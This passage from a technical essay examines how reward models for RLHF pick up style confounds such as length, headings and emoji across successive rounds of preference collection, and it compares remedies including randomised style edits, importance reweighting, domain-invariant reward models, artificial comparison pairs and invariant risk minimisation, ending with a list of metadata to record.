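The total change is −0.34. Moving along the top row changes only the labels and adds 0.02, and then moving down the right-hand column changes only the responses and subtracts 0.36. The developer would conclude that the new responses caused the reversal and that the raters' treatment of the old responses barely changed. The 0.02 may be noise. With separate samples, each cell would need about 80,000 comparisons for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. Relabelling the same pairs would need somewhat fewer, because their quality is the same both times.

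The developer cannot fill the empty cell afterwards, because the new policy did not exist when the old round's raters were at work. Rehiring those raters and giving them the old guidelines would not restore their earlier habits. The missing number matters if raters have changed their view of something that the old responses rarely contain. For example, they may have grown tired of emoji, which only the new policy uses heavily. The old round's raters might then have produced a coefficient of 0 on the new responses, in which case the change in labels accounts for −0.14 on those responses and the change in responses for −0.20. If the raters' change instead has the same effect on old and new responses, the missing coefficient is −0.16. The three observed cells are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't determine the Shapley split described earlier.

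Guideline revisions are an exception because the developer chooses when they happen. Just before the switch, raters can judge a sample of the new policy's responses under the old guidelines. This provides the missing combination of new policy and old guidelines, but it doesn't account for gradual drift.

The published studies closest to this design hold either the source of the responses or the labeller fixed. Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models corresponds to the top row, as do the repeated comparisons between the same two sources in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) kept the labeller fixed while the policy changed. In four of its tasks, the labels came from a formula, such as the number of different nouns in a response. A reward model trained once, on 50,000 comparisons, generally became less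 accurate on the policy's newer responses and at some points did no better than chance. One that received between 1,000 and 4,000 fresh labels during training stayed above chance and sometimes improved. Because the formula stayed the same, the new responses must have caused the first model's decline. A formula also makes the empty cell easy to fill, which is an advantage of simulations over work with people.

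Even with all four cells, the table would only show why an apparent effect changed. The 0.20 in the first cell could itself be confounded.

### Randomised style edits

Removing the confounding requires intervening on the text. The developer could toss a coin for each response to decide whether to strip out its headings before a rater sees it. Quality then has no effect on which responses keep their headings. The edits also restore overlap when a policy puts headings in every response.

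A rater can compare a response with its own edited version, which makes quality equal by construction. With 1,600 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.05, small enough to detect an effect of 0.2. But two texts that differ only in their headings draw attention to the headings. Alternatively, the developer can edit randomly chosen responses within ordinary pairs. This is closer to normal labelling, but quality differences then shrink the coefficient by a different amount in each round. It seems sensible to collect some pairs of each kind.

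The experiment needs repeating each round, even with the same raters, because an edit's effect can depend on the conversation and the length of the responses.

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on reward models. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data. They then added it at random to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled responses, and recorded how often the reward model's top-scoring response out of 8 or 64 contained it. If the phrase had no effect on the scores, the top-scoring response would contain it as often as the sampled responses do, so any excess measures the phrase's effect. The effect was larger for an ordinary reward model than for one trained with their augmentation method, described below. The same procedure would work with human raters.

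Software can delete bold type or emoji without changing anything else. Length and tone are harder to change in isolation because changing them means rewriting the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that a paraphrase meant to change only style may accidentally alter the content, and that paraphrases do not reflect the variety of styles a reward model encounters later. Rewriting twice, as Reber and colleagues do, addresses the accidental changes if they are the same in both directions, but not the limited variety of styles.

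### Reweighting old comparisons

Instead of collecting new labels, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They train the first policy as usual, then retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to write. The loss for each comparison becomes

w^η · [−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))],

where w is the ratio of probabilities given earlier. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, flattens the weights to stop a few pairs from dominating. The policy then trains on the new reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy rather than the original one, and the cycle repeats.

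A large reward model both supplied the labels and judged the finished policies. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with three stages of the new method, averaged over three runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on short chat responses were smaller, about three percentage points.

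It is less clear that the weights deserve the credit. In the language-model experiments, η was 0.001. Take a pair of 106-token responses in which every token is 10% more likely under the new policy. The raw weight is about 600 million, and the flattened weight is 1.02. Such weights barely distinguish one comparison from another. Ackermann and colleagues also report what happens when parts of the method are missing:

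| Training method, one run each | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the optimiser and value estimates reset between stages | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference for the KL penalty gives about two thirds of the gain without any reweighting. The published ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether reweighting contributes to the gain. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.03 produced no clear trend, although every value beat PPO.

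The labeller was the same throughout, as the method requires. The method also requires the probability that the old policy gave each response, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation when comparisons come from other policies. In a real project, even that probability may not be enough, because responses may be filtered before raters see them. For example, if raters saw only the highest-reward response out of 16 samples, a response at the 90th percentile of reward was about 3.3 times as likely to reach them as the policy's probability implies, and a median response was about 2,000 times less likely.

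Reweighting also estimates a different quantity from a randomised edit. In the best-of-four example, perfect weights would change the old round's coefficient from 0.20 to −0.14. The new coefficient correctly predicts the association between style and winning among the new policy's responses, but the true effect of style is still 0.2. When a reward model's only input is style, reweighting the old data to match the new policy's responses also introduces that policy's confounding.

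This makes the method useful for the empty cell in the two-by-two table. Reweighting old labels to match the new responses estimates how the old round's raters would have judged those responses. With best-of-four selection, no pair needs a weight above 16, and 10,000 old pairs are worth about 1,900 new ones. After long PPO training, the raw weights would be unusable, and flattening them heavily would move the estimate back towards the old coefficient. Reweighting also can't supply emoji that the old policy never wrote. Gauthier and colleagues see importance weighting as a complement to their steering correction, which acts on the policy's training.

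### Adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses

Labelling new responses is much more expensive than generating them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, therefore combine labelled comparisons from one source with unlabelled responses from another, which here would be the old and new policies. Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to the language model. The first is an ordinary reward, trained on the labelled comparisons. The second is a critic, trained to make the average scores of old and new responses as different as possible, within a limit on how steeply the scores may change. The gap between these averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. The language model is trained at the same time to represent the responses in a way that makes this distance small. If this succeeds,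 whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in the old data should also do so in the new data.

The theoretical argument is a bound:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K is the steepest rate at which the reward can change. The bound needs an assumption that the theorem does not state, namely that responses close to one another also have similar true quality. Otherwise a tiny shift could turn winners into losers while W stayed close to zero. It also assumes that the same true reward applies to old and new responses, so it offers no protection against a change in raters.

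Wu and Choudhury tested the method during PPO on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer, such as how to "kill" a Python process, or refuse. After each of 20 passes, they sampled one response per prompt from the latest policy and adapted the reward model to these responses. The 2-billion-parameter policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. Another language model classified each response as complying or refusing. The task is narrow and provides little evidence about length or formatting.

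A separate test, closer to the problem of style, required the reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods. If every training list contains four fruits and one other food, the model can always answer correctly by picking the food that isn't a fruit, but that rule fails on a list of four desserts and one other food. Across 20 combinations of food categories, accuracy on the new category was 32% with ordinary training and 56% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing.

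Wu and Choudhury point out that alignment can go wrong in the same task, because the model could match fruit in the old lists with vegetables in the new ones and carry the false rule across. They add that training against a critic can be unstable. Successive rounds of RLHF add another difficulty, because the new policy is supposed to write better responses than the old one. If the model's representation makes the two sets of responses indistinguishable, the rewards must have the same distribution on both, so they don't reflect the improvement. Partial alignment is probably the most a developer should want.

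### Adding artificial comparisons

Another group of methods changes the training data to stop style from predicting the label. Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, adds pairs that include responses borrowed from other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as a tie. Winning responses with headings therefore also appear as borrowed responses that lose or tie. For example, if responses with headings win 60% of the original pairs in which only one response has them, adding two borrowed pairs for every original one lowers that win rate to 53%.

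Liu and colleagues added artificial pairs to 700,000 comparisons, keeping mainly the pairs that a first reward model got clearly wrong, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's labels wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

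Liu and colleagues argue that this training removes the arrow from style to label. That claim seems too strong, because a flexible reward model can detect when a response is off topic. It could therefore learn to ignore headings in borrowed responses and still reward headings in relevant ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* works on quality instead. Its method, Crome, has a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite responses to be better or worse on one of them. The label follows from the direction of the rewrite. Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and treats them as ties, with the loss

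−½ · [log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)],

where Δr is the difference in score. This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. With a 9-billion-parameter model that judges pairs directly, accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training.

RRM can only balance styles that its data contain, so if the policy starts using emoji in a later round, a reward model trained earlier will not have been trained to handle them. Crome may cover new styles better because it doesn't need a list of them. Its reward model did better on 21 of 23 kinds of surface change, such as added punctuation or irrelevant code, that its training had not specifically included. However, these tests altered existing responses rather than using output from a newly trained policy. Crome explicitly assumes that the link from quality to reward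 would survive a change of labeller or response generator, while the correlations with style might not, but its experiments do not test this across rounds. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, which separates relevant from irrelevant factors inside the model, also reports better results on unseen datasets, but those are not successive rounds either.

RRM's artificial pairs need no human labels, so a developer could cover new styles by building pairs from the new policy's responses before any rater has seen one. This would make the reward model less likely to favour emoji by default.

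The artificial ties express the developer's decision that style should not count. They don't measure how much raters like a style. If raters really prefer headings, a reward model that gives headings no weight misrepresents their preferences, though the developer may have intended this. To measure how strong those preferences are, the developer still needs randomised edits.

### Penalising differences between rounds

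Having several rounds also makes it possible to look for a reward that fits all of them equally well. Invariant causal prediction does this by testing sets of variables. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the idea into a training penalty. In its usual form, the developer imagines multiplying every score by a number w and asks whether moving w away from 1 would improve the fit in any single round. The training loss is

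Σ_t [L_t + λ · (dL_t/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1,

where L_t is the average loss in round t and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Developer A's data, a reward that gives the longer response an advantage of 0.36 fits the first round perfectly, so the derivative there is zero. In the second round, the longer response wins only 41% of the time, and the derivative is 0.066. A reward based on correctness has a derivative of zero in both rounds. Training with a large λ therefore favors the correctness-based reward over the length-based one, if the reward model can detect correctness in the text.

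*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to text classification, states that the misleading correlations must vary between environments while the relation of interest stays fixed. Its experiments create this variation deliberately, but RLHF rounds may not provide it. If longer responses are better to the same degree in every round, as under ideal KL-penalised training, the IRM penalty is zero for a reward that favours length, and adding more rounds of the same kind does not change that.

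A change in the raters does more harm. Suppose developer A's raters become more careful, as in the earlier example. A reward based on correctness and fitted to the first round then has a derivative of −0.069 in the second, about as large as the derivative for length, so the penalty pushes the reward model away from correctness too. The developer would learn of this in advance by having old pairs relabelled.

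*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that this form of the penalty does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit when there are few training environments. Llama 3 had only six rounds. Splitting each round by topic or policy snapshot would give more environments, but they may differ less in the ways the method relies on.

*CIRR* (2025), a recommendation system, allows time periods to serve as environments, which is the closest analogue to collection rounds, but it explicitly does not claim formal causal identification. In RLHF, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) uses an algorithm to divide the data into groups and trains the policy to reduce the disparities between them. This method outperformed ordinary PPO on assistant and summarisation tasks, but the result doesn't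 show whether using collection rounds as the groups would work as well.

### What to record with each comparison

Most of these methods depend on facts that are easy to save during collection and difficult to reconstruct later.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Policy version behind each response | Separates within-version from cross-version pairs |
| Temperature and other sampling settings, any best-of-n selection, and each response's log-probability | Makes importance weights possible |
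| Round and date | Allows the interaction test and environments based on time |
| Guideline version and the exact question put to the rater | Dates deliberate changes to the label mechanism |
| An anonymous rater code | Separates a change of staff from a change in individuals |
| Any edit to the response's style, and whether it was random | Identifies the comparisons that support a causal estimate |

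The log-probability needs particular care because recomputing it requires the old model's weights and the exact sampling settings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends storing rubrics, prompts, thresholds and scaling rules under the same version as the reward model, since all of them are part of the reward.

Developers should also keep the comparisons they exclude from training and record the rule that excluded them. For example, a later analyst would need the pairs that Nie and colleagues' style filter removes to measure how raters respond to large differences in style.
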